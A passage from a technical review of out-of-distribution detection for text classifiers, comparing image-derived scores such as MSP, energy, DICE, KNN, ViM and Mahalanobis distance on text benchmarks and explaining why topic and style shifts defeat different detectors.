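BERT almost always recognised supported intents but missed between 40% and 60% of the out-of-scope queries. Rasa, an open-source toolkit for building dialogue systems, caught the most, 66%, with 250 out-of-scope training examples. More out-of-scope examples helped only if they were the right kind. BERT's filter caught fewer out-of-scope queries with the Wikipedia sentences than without them, although some simpler classifiers improved. The two filters also trained on different numbers of in-scope queries, so the sentences may not account for the whole change. Wikipedia sentences are easy to tell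 from spoken requests, so learning to reject them may do little to help a filter catch requests for unsupported services.

Later researchers varied the test. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) also ran it on single domains with 15 intents each, because a bank's assistant would not normally need to handle recipes. Researchers also commonly leave some intents out of training. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) trained on 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents in CLINC150, Banking77 (77 kinds of question to a bank) and StackOverflow (20 classes of technical question).

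### Does the gap still exist?

Arora and colleagues wrote in 2021 that OOD detection had until recently received less attention for text. In 2023, *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* still described research on text as limited, and all eight methods it tested came from computer vision. Lang and colleagues presented their 2023 survey as the first review of OOD detection for text, two years after a survey for computer vision had appeared.

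Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect but suggests that text still has a narrower set of shared tests than images. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) tests a new method on CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow, the same three datasets as the 2024 paper. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) also uses CLINC150 and mentions two earlier clustering studies that discarded the out-of-scope queries. All three datasets consist of short questions and requests, so good results on them are weak evidence of how a method would perform on contracts or medical notes. However, researchers now study shifts in text under other names, as in recent work on AI-text detectors and guardrail models.

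A lack of suitable data explains part of the delay. The nature of text may explain the rest, since Lang and colleagues argue that methods for text need to be developed separately.

### Words do not change by small amounts

ODIN's second step depends on being able to change an image slightly. A pixel can become a little brighter, and the image still shows the same dog. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way, because a language model stores "parcel" as an entry in a numbered vocabulary, and the next entry may be an unrelated word. Replacing "parcel" with "refund" would be a large change and might send the ticket to another team.

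A developer could apply the gradient step to the model's word vectors, but the altered vectors would normally not match any words, so the detector would be scoring something that no user could have typed. Step sizes tuned for colour values would not apply either.

ODIN's temperature scaling works on logits, which text classifiers also produce, so developers can use it on text. It may be the more useful of ODIN's two parts, since *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that temperature scaling generally separates ID from OOD images better than changing the input does.

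Discrete words also make it easier to create artificial OOD examples for training a detector. Lang and colleagues point out that replacing phrases in ID text can produce good ones. For example, changing "My parcel has not arrived" to "My visa has not arrived" gives a fluent sentence that fits none of the router's classes. The examples need careful filtering, since "My package has not arrived" is still an ordinary delivery ticket. Adding noise to pixels works less well because it rarely produces a convincing image of something else.

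### Length distorts likelihood

Some detectors don't use a classifier's output at all. They train a generative model, which learns how probable different inputs are, and flag inputs with a low likelihood. For text this is a language model. It predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, and the likelihood of the whole text is the product of those predictions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

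log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})

Every token normally makes a text's log-likelihood more negative, so long texts look unlikely just because they are long. Suppose a familiar ticket has 200 tokens with a typical probability of 1/20 each, and a strange one has 10 tokens with a typical probability of 1/200. Their log-likelihoods are about −599 and −53. The strange ticket looks far more likely, although its tokens are typically less probable.

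Arora and colleagues ran into this problem with a language model fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, which average about 230 words. They used SST-2 excerpts, which average about ten words, as the OOD text. When the detection score was the likelihood of the whole text, the AUROC was close to 0 because nearly every OOD excerpt had a higher likelihood than nearly every IMDb review. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens raised the AUROC to 96.9%.

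Dividing by length does not remove every effect of length. An average over ten words varies much more from one text to the next than an average over 230. If words were independent, it would vary nearly five times as much. A threshold set on long reviews may therefore be wrong for short ones, even when both are equally familiar.

Image researchers rarely face this problem because they resize images to the dimensions the model expects, but image likelihoods can mislead in another way. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photos of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10's own test images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has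 3,072 colour values, so Glow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood by about 3,300 bits per image on average, although they look nothing like the training data.

Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing (1.83 bits against 2.96). Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. However, it did not appear when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how much the images in each dataset vary.

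A high likelihood does not mean that an input resembles the training data, so one response is to flag inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that this method also has limits. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces assigned CIFAR images likelihoods so similar to those of real faces that no threshold could reject the images without also rejecting faces. The likelihoods overlapped less for two other kinds of model, so the choice of model matters as well as the data.

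Language models have a comparable weakness, since they can assign a higher probability to repetitive OOD text than to ordinary ID text. In both cases, the input may be easy to predict even though it is unlike the training data.

### What the model has already read

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained their CIFAR networks on CIFAR images alone, so if those images included no kitchens, the networks had never processed one. For text, according to Lang and colleagues, the standard starting point has become a model pretrained on a broad collection of writing. The ticket router was never trained on a ticket about vaccinations, but its language model has probably processed thousands of pages about them.

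This background knowledge makes it harder to predict how a detector will behave. The model may embed the vaccination question far from questions about parcels and refunds, which would help a detector that compares embeddings. It may also classify text in an unfamiliar style correctly and with high confidence, which makes MSP unlikely to flag that text.

One comparison points to the second possibility. Hendrycks and Gimpel's simple film-review classifier separated IMDb reviews from critics' snippets with an AUROC of 94%. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on IMDb and used SST-2 excerpts as OOD text, MSP reached only 82.6%. RoBERTa classified 89.2% of those excerpts correctly, so much of its confidence was justified. The snippets and many training details differed between the two studies, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the lower score.

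Pretraining does not cover every input. Lang and colleagues note that even a large language model's knowledge stops at a cut-off date, after which people can invent new tasks. Image researchers have also begun to use models pretrained on pictures and captions, so this difference between the fields is shrinking.

### Word order, style and context

A sentence can lose its meaning when its words are reordered. "You cancelled my order but charged my card" is a billing complaint, but "You charged my order but cancelled my card" uses the same words and makes little sense to a shop. Shuffling a photo's pixels turns it into visible noise, whereas shuffling a sentence leaves its vocabulary intact, so a detector that relies mainly on vocabulary will miss the change. Hendrycks and Gimpel's film-review classifier could not detect it, because an average of word vectors is the same in any order. Modern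 language models do process word order, but in the eight-method benchmark, detectors built on RoBERTa still had trouble recognising shuffled headlines.

Style and content are also hard to separate in text. Blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its label, but a text's style often carries information about its label, as it does in detecting AI writing. Sarcasm can also reverse the meaning of a review.

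Arora and colleagues define background and semantic features as independent parts of a text, which they acknowledge is a simplification. This is evident in their own test pairs, where they count the move from SNLI to RTE as a background shift even though SNLI sorts sentence pairs into three classes and RTE into two.

They also discuss a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, some of which mention a religion, race or gender. They treat such a mention as background, since it should not affect the label. But a classifier may learn to use it anyway. A standard BERT classifier did, and its accuracy was 34.2% lower on the group it classified least accurately than on average. A detector that flags comments about a minority more often would send more of them to reviewers, which could prevent errors or single those users out again.

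Context also makes detection harder for text. "Yes, the second one" may be an ordinary message or an unsupported request, depending on what the assistant just asked. Lang and colleagues point out that most vision models process one image at a time, while a detector for dialogue should take earlier turns into account.

### Tests that are too easy

The easiest way to test a detector is to take two existing datasets and treat one as ID and the other as OOD. For instance, researchers have combined film reviews with sentence pairs from a test of logical inference. Arora and colleagues exclude such combinations as unrealistic because users usually know what a system is for. This reasoning applies better to a chatbot than to a document pipeline, where software may forward whatever it receives. But even for a pipeline, a test that used only unrelated text would not show how the detector handles a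 slightly unusual invoice.

Paired datasets also differ in ways unrelated to the classifier's task. Arora and colleagues measured how easy these differences are to detect by training a simple classifier on word counts from both the ID and OOD sources. The table compares its AUROC with that of MSP, which used no OOD examples.

| ID data | OOD data | Word counts | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | SST-2 excerpts | 100.0% | 82.6% |
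| SNLI sentence pairs | RTE sentence pairs | 99.8% | 78.7% |
| 4 classes of Wikipedia article | 10 other classes | 99.6% | 88.8% |
| 5 classes of news | 36 other classes | 72.0% | 78.9% |

In the first three rows, vocabulary alone identifies the source almost perfectly, so a detector could do well there without using any feature that matters for the label. The news classes were much harder to tell apart by vocabulary, and on them MSP did better than the classifier trained on OOD examples.

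A more realistic test keeps the task and changes one thing about the text. Researchers can hold out some of the classes, as in the last two rows, or keep the classes and change the domain, for example from film reviews to restaurant reviews. Held-out classes are not always hard to detect, as the Wikipedia articles show. Larson and colleagues add that these classes form a few coherent groups, while real users' requests are much more varied. Hiding 75% of Banking77's intents also leaves about 19 known intents and 58 unknown ones, which would be strange for a working bank assistant. Out-of-scope queries written by people avoid these problems, but they are expensive to collect, and crowd workers answering a prompt may not ask what real customers would.

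Vision benchmarks drew similar criticism. ODIN's OOD inputs were random noise and photos from unrelated collections. Yang and colleagues report the complaint that early benchmarks often used easy OOD datasets, which a detector could spot from superficial differences between collections. They say researchers have since moved towards near-OOD images and new classes. Several vision papers from 2020, including *Generalized ODIN*, turned to more realistic shifts, and Arora and colleagues observe that no single detector performs best on all of these newer tests.

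## Do detection scores designed for images work on text?

Scores that measure distances between embeddings have worked well on both photographs and text, but scores computed from the classifier's output are less reliable. Several of them beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on unfamiliar topics but not on unfamiliar sources of reviews. Two that did well on photographs, DICE and KL-matching, do worse than MSP on text.

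All the scores below work with a classifier that has finished training. The developer needs no OOD text and doesn't have to retrain anything, although most of the scores require statistics from the ID training data. They start from the embedding h, a list of 768 numbers in RoBERTa-base (the smaller of the two standard versions of RoBERTa), and from the logits, which the final layer computes from h:

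z_k = w_k · h + b_k

w_k contains the 768 weights of class k, and b_k is a constant. Higher scores still mean ID, so some of the formulas below reverse the sign used in the original papers.

### Scores computed from the output

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the top probability with the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

s(x) = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

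Energy is the negative of this score, so familiar inputs have low energy. The vaccination question had logits of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.2, which give an MSP of 87.5% and a score of log 22.96, or 3.13. A message with logits of 13.0, 10.5 and 10.2 has the same MSP, because every logit is 10 higher, but its score is 13.13. A score threshold of 8 would flag the vaccination question and accept the other message, whereas no MSP threshold can separate them.

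The two scores are closely related:

log MSP = z_max − s(x)

For the vaccination question, this is 3.0 − 3.13 = −0.13, the logarithm of 0.875. Liu and colleagues note that the top logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes part of the signal. In their example, a familiar photo and a house number have MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six collections of OOD images, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

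Energy and MSP usually differ less than they do for the two invented messages. Each training step changes the final-layer weights by amounts that cancel out across the classes, so an input's logits normally sum to nearly zero. With two classes, the logits are therefore nearly opposite, such as 2 and −2, and energy ranks inputs in almost the same order as MSP. With more classes, the rankings can differ more. The refund question that suited both the returns and billing teams has logits of 6.0, 4.2 and −3.0. Its energy score is 6.15, well above that of the vaccination question, although its MSP is slightly lower.

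ReAct corrects the embedding before computing energy. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, studied a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that OOD photos made some of the numbers in its embeddings unusually large, which can inflate the logits. ReAct caps every number at a limit c:

h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

If the cap c is 1.0, an embedding that contains 0.4, 0.9 and 7.0 becomes 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0. The final layer then computes new logits from the capped embedding, and the detection score is their energy. Setting c at the 90th percentile of the values for ID photos lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 58.4% to 31.4%, but setting it at the 65th percentile raised the average to 74.6%. Sun and colleagues assume in their mathematical analysis that embeddings contain no negative numbers, but RoBERTa's embeddings do.

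DICE leaves the embedding alone and removes weights from the final layer. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, measure how much each number in the embedding contributes to each class on average over the training data:

v_ik = average of (w_ik × hᵢ)

DICE keeps the weights with the largest contributions, sets the others to zero and computes energy from the new logits. The rationale is that a class depends on a small share of the weights, while OOD inputs add noise through the rest. On the same ImageNet tests, DICE reduced the average FPR95 from 58.4% to 34.8%.

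KL-matching uses all the probabilities. For each class k, the developer takes the ID inputs that the classifier assigned to that class and averages their probabilities into a typical profile d_k. The score is the distance from an input's probabilities p to the closest profile, with a minus sign:

s(x) = −min_k KL(p ‖ d_k), where KL(p ‖ d) = p₁ log(p₁/d₁) + … + p_K log(p_K/d_K)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. With 1,000 classes, a class's profile can record which other classes the classifier usually confuses with it, such as similar breeds of dog. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, measured an average AUROC of 83.6% for KL-matching on an ImageNet classifier, compared with 77.3% for MSP.

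GradNorm is based on gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that training would make to each weight. It computes the gradient of the final layer's weights for a target that splits the probability equally between the classes, then adds up the sizes of all its entries. The sum simplifies to a product:

s(x) = (|h₁| + … + |h_m|) × (|p₁ − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|)

The first factor is the magnitude of the embedding, which has m = 768 dimensions in RoBERTa-base, and the second measures how far the probabilities are from an even split. The second factor is 1.08 for the vaccination question, and would be 1.33 if the classifier were completely certain of one of the three classes. With two classes, the second factor ranks inputs exactly as MSP does, so GradNorm's ranking can differ from MSP's only because of the embedding's magnitude.

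### Distances between embeddings

Mahalanobis distance compares an input's embedding with the average embedding μ_k of each class and uses the closest:

s(x) = −min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

The matrix Σ describes how much each number in the embedding varies within a class and which numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to distance in directions where ID inputs vary little. For example, an embedding might have only two numbers, which vary independently within a class with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A text that differs from the class average by 2 in the first number alone scores −(2/2)² = −1, while one that differs by 2 in the second alone scores −(2/0.5)² = −16, although both are the same ordinary distance from the average.

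Results for this score on images depend heavily on the setup. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report an average AUROC of 55.5%, and Wang and colleagues report 86.6%. The two teams used different networks and partly different OOD photos, but the choice of layers may explain more of the gap. Wang and colleagues used only the final embedding, and their result fell to 56% when they added information from earlier layers.

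K-nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) does without class averages. The developer stores the embeddings of the training texts, usually after scaling each to a length of one, and measures the distance from a new text to its n-th closest neighbour:

s(x) = −‖h − h₍ₙ₎‖

KNN requires more storage than Mahalanobis distance, but it makes no assumption about the shape of a class. If billing tickets form two separate clusters, one about double charges and one about missing refunds, their average may lie in the empty space between them. KNN would still give a low score to a text in that space.

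Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines an embedding distance with energy. The three-team router's logits depend on at most three directions in a space of 768 dimensions. An unfamiliar text can differ from every ticket in the other directions without changing any logit. Wang and colleagues therefore find the directions that account for most of the training embeddings. For an embedding the size of RoBERTa's they would keep 512. The part of a new embedding that lies outside those directions is the residual, and r(x) is its length:

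s(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − α × r(x)

The constant α is the average top logit on the training data divided by the average residual, which puts the two terms on the same scale. In the original version, α × r(x) is the logit of an extra class that means "none of these", and the score is the probability of that class. Reversing the sign of that score ranks inputs in the same order as the formula above.

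Suppose the router's top logit averages 6 on training tickets and the residual averages 2, so α is 3. An ordinary ticket with an energy score of 6.2 and a residual of 2 gets a ViM score of 6.2 − 3 × 2 = 0.2. The message with logits of 13.0, 10.5 and 10.2 had an energy score of 13.13, which made it look very familiar. If its residual is 6, its ViM score is 13.13 − 3 × 6 = −4.87, and ViM would flag it. On ImageNet, ViM reached an average AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 78.5% for energy alone and 84.1% for the residual alone.

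### Eight scores on the same text

Mateusz Baran and colleagues tested MSP and all of these scores except Mahalanobis distance in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base five times for each task, with different random seeds, and averaged the results.

Their first set of tests used a classifier for HuffPost headlines. They merged similar news categories into 17 classes, trained the classifier on the seven most common and held out the other ten. The classifier correctly classified 82.4% of headlines from the seven training classes. The table gives the AUROC (in per cent) of each score for six kinds of OOD text.

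| Score | Held-out news topics | Tweets | SST-2 excerpts | IMDb reviews | Other languages | Shuffled headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.2 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 96.6 | 95.1 | 59.0 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 84.8 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 60.1 |
| ReAct | 77.5 | 84.5 | 92.4 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 60.0 |
| GradNorm | 77.2 | 81.8 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 60.5 |
| KL-matching | 62.9 | 54.0 | 67.7 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 50.6 |
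| DICE | 58.2 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 51.2 |
| KNN | 80.1 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 67.6 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 89.2 | 96.0 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 60.7 |

KNN came first in every column, but every score did poorly on the held-out news topics. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar headlines, MSP also accepted 82.3% of headlines on new topics, KNN accepted 73.9%, and ViM, the best at this threshold, accepted 71.5%. A news site that relied on any of these detectors at that threshold would misfile most stories that belong to none of its sections.

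The second set of tests separated new topics from new sources. For new topics, Baran and colleagues used newsgroup posts about computers, politics and sport. They trained a classifier to sort posts in one area into four or five narrower subjects, and used posts from the other two areas as OOD text. For new sources, they trained classifiers to tell praise from criticism in IMDb reviews, Yelp reviews or SST-2 excerpts, and tested each classifier on the other two datasets. Each design gives six pairings, and the first two columns of results below are simple averages of the AUROC over the six.

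| Score | New topics, average | New review sources, average | IMDb to Yelp | SST-2 to Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.0 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| Energy | 95.7 | 81.3 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| ReAct | 95.6 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| GradNorm | 95.2 | 72.2 | 66.2 | 61.3 |
| KL-matching | 78.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 | 51.3 |
| DICE | 53.3 | 47.8 | 49.6 | 35.4 |
| KNN | 96.6 | 92.3 | 97.5 | 87.8 |
| ViM | 98.1 | 91.2 | 98.4 | 80.1 |

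Energy, ReAct and GradNorm improved on MSP for new topics. On new review sources, energy and ReAct only matched MSP and GradNorm did much worse, because a change of style often leaves the evidence for the label intact. KNN and ViM improved on MSP for both kinds of shift, by more than 20 points for a classifier trained on IMDb and tested on Yelp.

The gap is even larger at a practical threshold, such as one that accepts 95% of IMDb reviews. At that threshold, MSP also accepted 92.3% of the Yelp reviews, while KNN accepted 15.1% and ViM 8.2%. However, a developer may not want a film-review classifier to reject Yelp reviews, because RoBERTa can label many of them correctly.

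### Where the image scores fail

DICE and KL-matching had a lower AUROC than MSP in all 20 comparisons. KL-matching's AUROC from IMDb to Yelp was 32.0%, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

A likely explanation is that the KL-matching formula penalises predictions for being more confident than average. For example, a two-class film-review classifier might be almost certain about most reviews but unsure about a few, so that its top probability averages 97%. A familiar review with a top probability of 99.99% differs from that average profile by 0.030, while an unfamiliar review with 95% differs by only 0.006, so KL-matching treats the unfamiliar review as more typical.

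Very uncertain reviews are still far from the profile, so KL-matching and MSP should agree about those. The FPR95 figures fit this account. Both scores accepted 92.3% of the unfamiliar reviews in the IMDb-to-Yelp pairing, and their figures differed by at most 0.3 points in all six pairings of review sources. KL-matching's lower AUROC must therefore come from how it orders the reviews above the threshold.

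ReAct made almost no difference on text. Its AUROC stayed within 0.7 points of energy's, whereas on ImageNet it had added nearly seven points. Perhaps unfamiliar text does not produce the unusually large activations that ReAct is meant to cap. ReAct's effect on images also depends on the network. Wang and colleagues found that on one ImageNet classifier, RepVGG, it reduced the AUROC from about 76% to 49%.

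Distance scores also have weaknesses. ViM was worse than MSP at separating headlines from IMDb reviews, with an AUROC of 90.6% against 96.6%. At the usual threshold, ViM failed to flag 86.5% of the reviews, compared with 19.6% for MSP and 0.2% for KNN. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM works poorly when a classifier trained on short texts is given long ones, since the headlines average ten words and the reviews 231. ViM was also much weaker when the classifier was trained on short SST-2 excerpts than when it was trained on full IMDb reviews.

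KNN was steadier, but it had trouble with the same short excerpts. For a classifier trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, KNN had a better AUROC than MSP (87.2% against 83.2%) but a worse FPR95 (88.3% against 77.7%). A developer who chose KNN for its AUROC alone would have let more unfamiliar reviews through at the FPR95 threshold. The FPR95 also varied by about 11 points between random seeds, so retraining could reverse their order.

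### Headlines made of shuffled words

Baran and colleagues tested whether the detectors would flag nonsensical text. They pooled the words of all the headlines in a category, shuffled them and divided them into texts of the original lengths. A scrambled politics headline is a few random words from thousands of politics headlines, and any reader would see at once that something was wrong with it.

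KNN reached an AUROC of 67.6% on scrambled headlines from the seven familiar categories, and no other score passed 61%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of real headlines, KNN also accepted 85.7% of the scrambled ones. Baran and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa still tends to behave like a bag-of-words model, which classifies text by the words it contains and ignores word order.

Scrambling headlines from the ten held-out categories made them easier to detect. AUROC rose from 74.2% to 80.5% for MSP and from 80.1% to 88.7% for KNN. This fits the same explanation, because the words in these headlines did not suggest a familiar class even before scrambling. But headlines are short and often leave out small connecting words, so word order may carry less information in them than in ordinary prose, and the results might be better on full sentences.

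### Mahalanobis distance in dialogue systems

Mahalanobis distance, the score missing from that benchmark, had already performed well on text. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) tested it on three datasets of requests to dialogue systems: CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS. CLINC150 has 150 intents. The OOD part of ROSTD consists mainly of subjective, vague or over-emotional remarks. SNIPS has only seven intents, some of which the researchers held out. They compared RoBERTa with a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older kind of network, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

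| Dataset | CNN, MSP | CNN, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa, MSP | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| ROSTD | 95.2 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | 93.7 | 87.1 | 95.3 | 97.6 |

With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on all three datasets. AUROC rose only slightly because MSP was already close to the maximum, but on CLINC150 the FPR95 fell from 12.5% to 7.3%. With the CNN, Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on SNIPS, so its performance also depends on the embeddings.

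Podolskiy and colleagues examined those embeddings to find out why. Fine-tuned RoBERTa placed the queries for each intent in a tight cluster. The cluster centres were nearly the same distance from the origin and at right angles to one another, whereas the CNN's centres pointed in more similar directions. Since the ID queries lie close to 150 centres, they take up only about 150 of the embedding's dimensions. Out-of-scope queries spread into the other dimensions, where ID queries hardly vary, and Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in those dimensions. ViM's residual relies on the same effect. Euclidean distance, which treats all directions alike, did much worse.

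The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, although that does not rule out other ways of using distances in pretrained models. The combination also suits small devices, because distilled models (compact copies trained to imitate larger ones) did about as well as the originals with Mahalanobis distance. MSP was less accurate with the distilled models than with the originals.

Mislabelled queries in the test data caused the top errors on CLINC150. For example, the dataset labels a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope, although weather is one of the 150 intents. Other errors involved near-OOD requests, such as the unsupported request "read my friend's text message", which the detector accepted because the assistant supports sending a text message.

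These tests involve new intents in short requests, so they show little about new styles. A later review, *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model* (2024), also includes a comparison in which Mahalanobis distance was only slightly better than cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings. The review concludes that Mahalanobis distance has some advantage for models like RoBERTa, but not an absolute lead.

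### How far the benchmark's ranking can be trusted

Baran and colleagues used a single encoder, RoBERTa-base, and no large language models. The ranking of scores on text could change with the network, as it does on images. Wang and colleagues found that energy had a higher AUROC than MSP on one ImageNet classifier (94.9% against 89.4%) but a lower one on another (71.1% against 78.0%).

The benchmark also took each score's settings from its original paper, where they had been tuned on images. This may put DICE in particular at a disadvantage, because Sun and Li used a validation procedure to choose how many weights to remove, and found that removing too many makes the detector worse. The results show that DICE does not work on text with these settings, but not whether it would work if tuned on text. KL-matching has no comparable setting to tune, so poor tuning is less likely to explain its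 failure.

The comparison between new topics and new sources also has a weakness, because the classifiers tested on new topics had four to seven classes, while those tested on new review sources had two. With two classes, energy can hardly rank inputs differently from MSP, whatever the kind of shift. Consistent with this, the two scores were within 1.1 points of each other in all six pairings of review sources. Energy's failure to improve on MSP there may therefore be due as much to the number of classes as to the change of source.

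The tweets support that suspicion. They differ sharply from headlines in style, yet energy beat MSP on them by ten points (84.8% against 74.8%). However, the classifier in that test had only seven of the 17 news classes, and the tweets' topics resemble those of all 17. Some tweets were therefore probably about topics the classifier had never learned, and energy may have detected those topics instead of the style. A cleaner experiment would change the source of the text while keeping the same seven classes.

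These doubts don't affect the distance scores much. KNN beat MSP in all 20 comparisons, which covered classifiers with two to seven classes and both short and long texts. ViM beat MSP in 18, and the two exceptions were the IMDb and Yelp reviews given to the headline classifier.

### Scores for text that a model writes

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapt two other OOD detection scores to detect hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. They treat each step of text generation as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. NCI measures how closely the embedding aligns with the weights of the most likely token, and fDBD measures how far the embedding would have to move before a different token became the most likely. They average each score over all the tokens in a response.

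Many OOD scores need statistics from the training data, which are impractical to collect for a large language model. Liu and colleagues replace the average training embedding with a point calculated from the model's final-layer weights. On grade-school maths problems answered by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, the two scores separated correct from incorrect responses with AUROCs of 76.3% and 75.6%. Perplexity, a standard measure based on the probabilities of the generated tokens, reached 69.6%.

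These figures measure how well a score predicts errors, and a model can make errors on familiar questions. The advantage over other methods can also shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in the dataset TriviaQA.

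## New topics and new styles defeat different detectors

In the benchmark by Baran and colleagues, energy beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on new topics but not on new sources of reviews. Two years earlier, Arora and colleagues had offered an explanation for such results in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They compared two approaches on 14 pairs of datasets and argued that a classifier's confidence, which they call calibration, responds mainly to semantic shift, while a language model's likelihood, which they call density estimation, better detects background shift.

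### Why a classifier ignores style

Arora and colleagues divide a text into semantic features m, which depend on the label, and background features b, such as length and formality, which do not. A semantic shift changes the distribution of m, and a background shift changes the distribution of b.

Suppose that the background has the same distribution in every class, and that within a class it varies independently of the semantic features. Then the probability of a text in class y is a product:

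p(m, b | y) = p(m | y) × p(b)

Bayes' rule turns this into the probability that a given text belongs to class y:

p(y | m, b) = p(m | y) p(b) p(y) / Σ p(m | y′) p(b) p(y′)

The sum runs over all classes y′. Since p(b) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, it cancels:

p(y | m, b) = p(m | y) p(y) / Σ p(m | y′) p(y′) = p(y | m)

A classifier that had learned these probabilities perfectly would be equally confident whatever the background, so MSP could not detect a background shift. The same property would let the classifier correctly label reviews written in a style absent from its training data.

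Nothing cancels in the probability of the text itself:

log p(x) = log p(m) + log p(b)

A language model estimates this quantity without using labels. An unusual style lowers it just as an unusual topic does, whether or not the style matters to the classifier's task. To correct for length, Arora and colleagues divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens n:

s(x) = (1/n) × log p(x)

Papers often report perplexity instead, which is exp(−s(x)). If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, its score is −1.39 and its perplexity is 4. This means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Familiar text has low perplexity and therefore a high detection score.

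### An example with two features

The difference is easiest to see when each input is two numbers, m and b. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the semantic value m averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, while the background value b averages 0 in both. Within each class, m and b are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The probability of the first class is then 1/(1 + exp(−2m)), which does not depend on b.

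The table starts from a familiar input and changes one value at a time. The last column gives the change in log density, the equivalent of log-likelihood for continuous numbers.

| Input | m | b | MSP | Change in log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.5 | 0 | 95.3% | – |
| Unfamiliar background | 1.5 | 10 | 95.3% | −50 |
| Halfway between the classes | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | +0.27 |
| Far beyond the first class | 8 | 0 | over 99.99% | −24.4 |

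Moving the background by 10 leaves MSP at 95.3% but lowers the log density by 10²/2 = 50. At the input halfway between the classes, MSP drops to its minimum, while the density rises slightly because the two classes overlap there.

The last row shows that an input can differ greatly from both classes in its semantic features and still lie on one class's side of the boundary, where the classifier is almost certain. The derivation therefore explains why MSP misses background shifts but doesn't guarantee that MSP will catch semantic ones. The ticket router's confident answer to the vaccination question is a milder case of this problem.

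Real text has far more than one background feature, which makes new topics harder for a language model to detect. With 50 independent background values like b, the log density of ordinary inputs would vary with a standard deviation of 5, so a new topic that lowered it by 2 or 3 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Fourteen pairs of datasets

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the labelled ID data to compute MSP. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text-generating language model, on the same data without the labels to compute likelihood. Two of the 14 pairs test new classes: the five most common HuffPost news categories against the other 36, and four classes of Wikipedia article against ten others. The other 12 pairs keep the same task, judging reviews or logical inference, but change the source of the text.

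The table gives the AUROC of each score and the change in RoBERTa's accuracy from the ID data to the OOD data. Accuracy has no meaning for the new classes because the correct label is not among RoBERTa's options.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | MSP | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 news classes | 36 other news classes | 60.2% | 78.9% | – |
| 4 Wikipedia classes | 10 other Wikipedia classes | 75.4% | 88.8% | – |
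| SST-2 | IMDb | 97.9% | 66.2% | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 |
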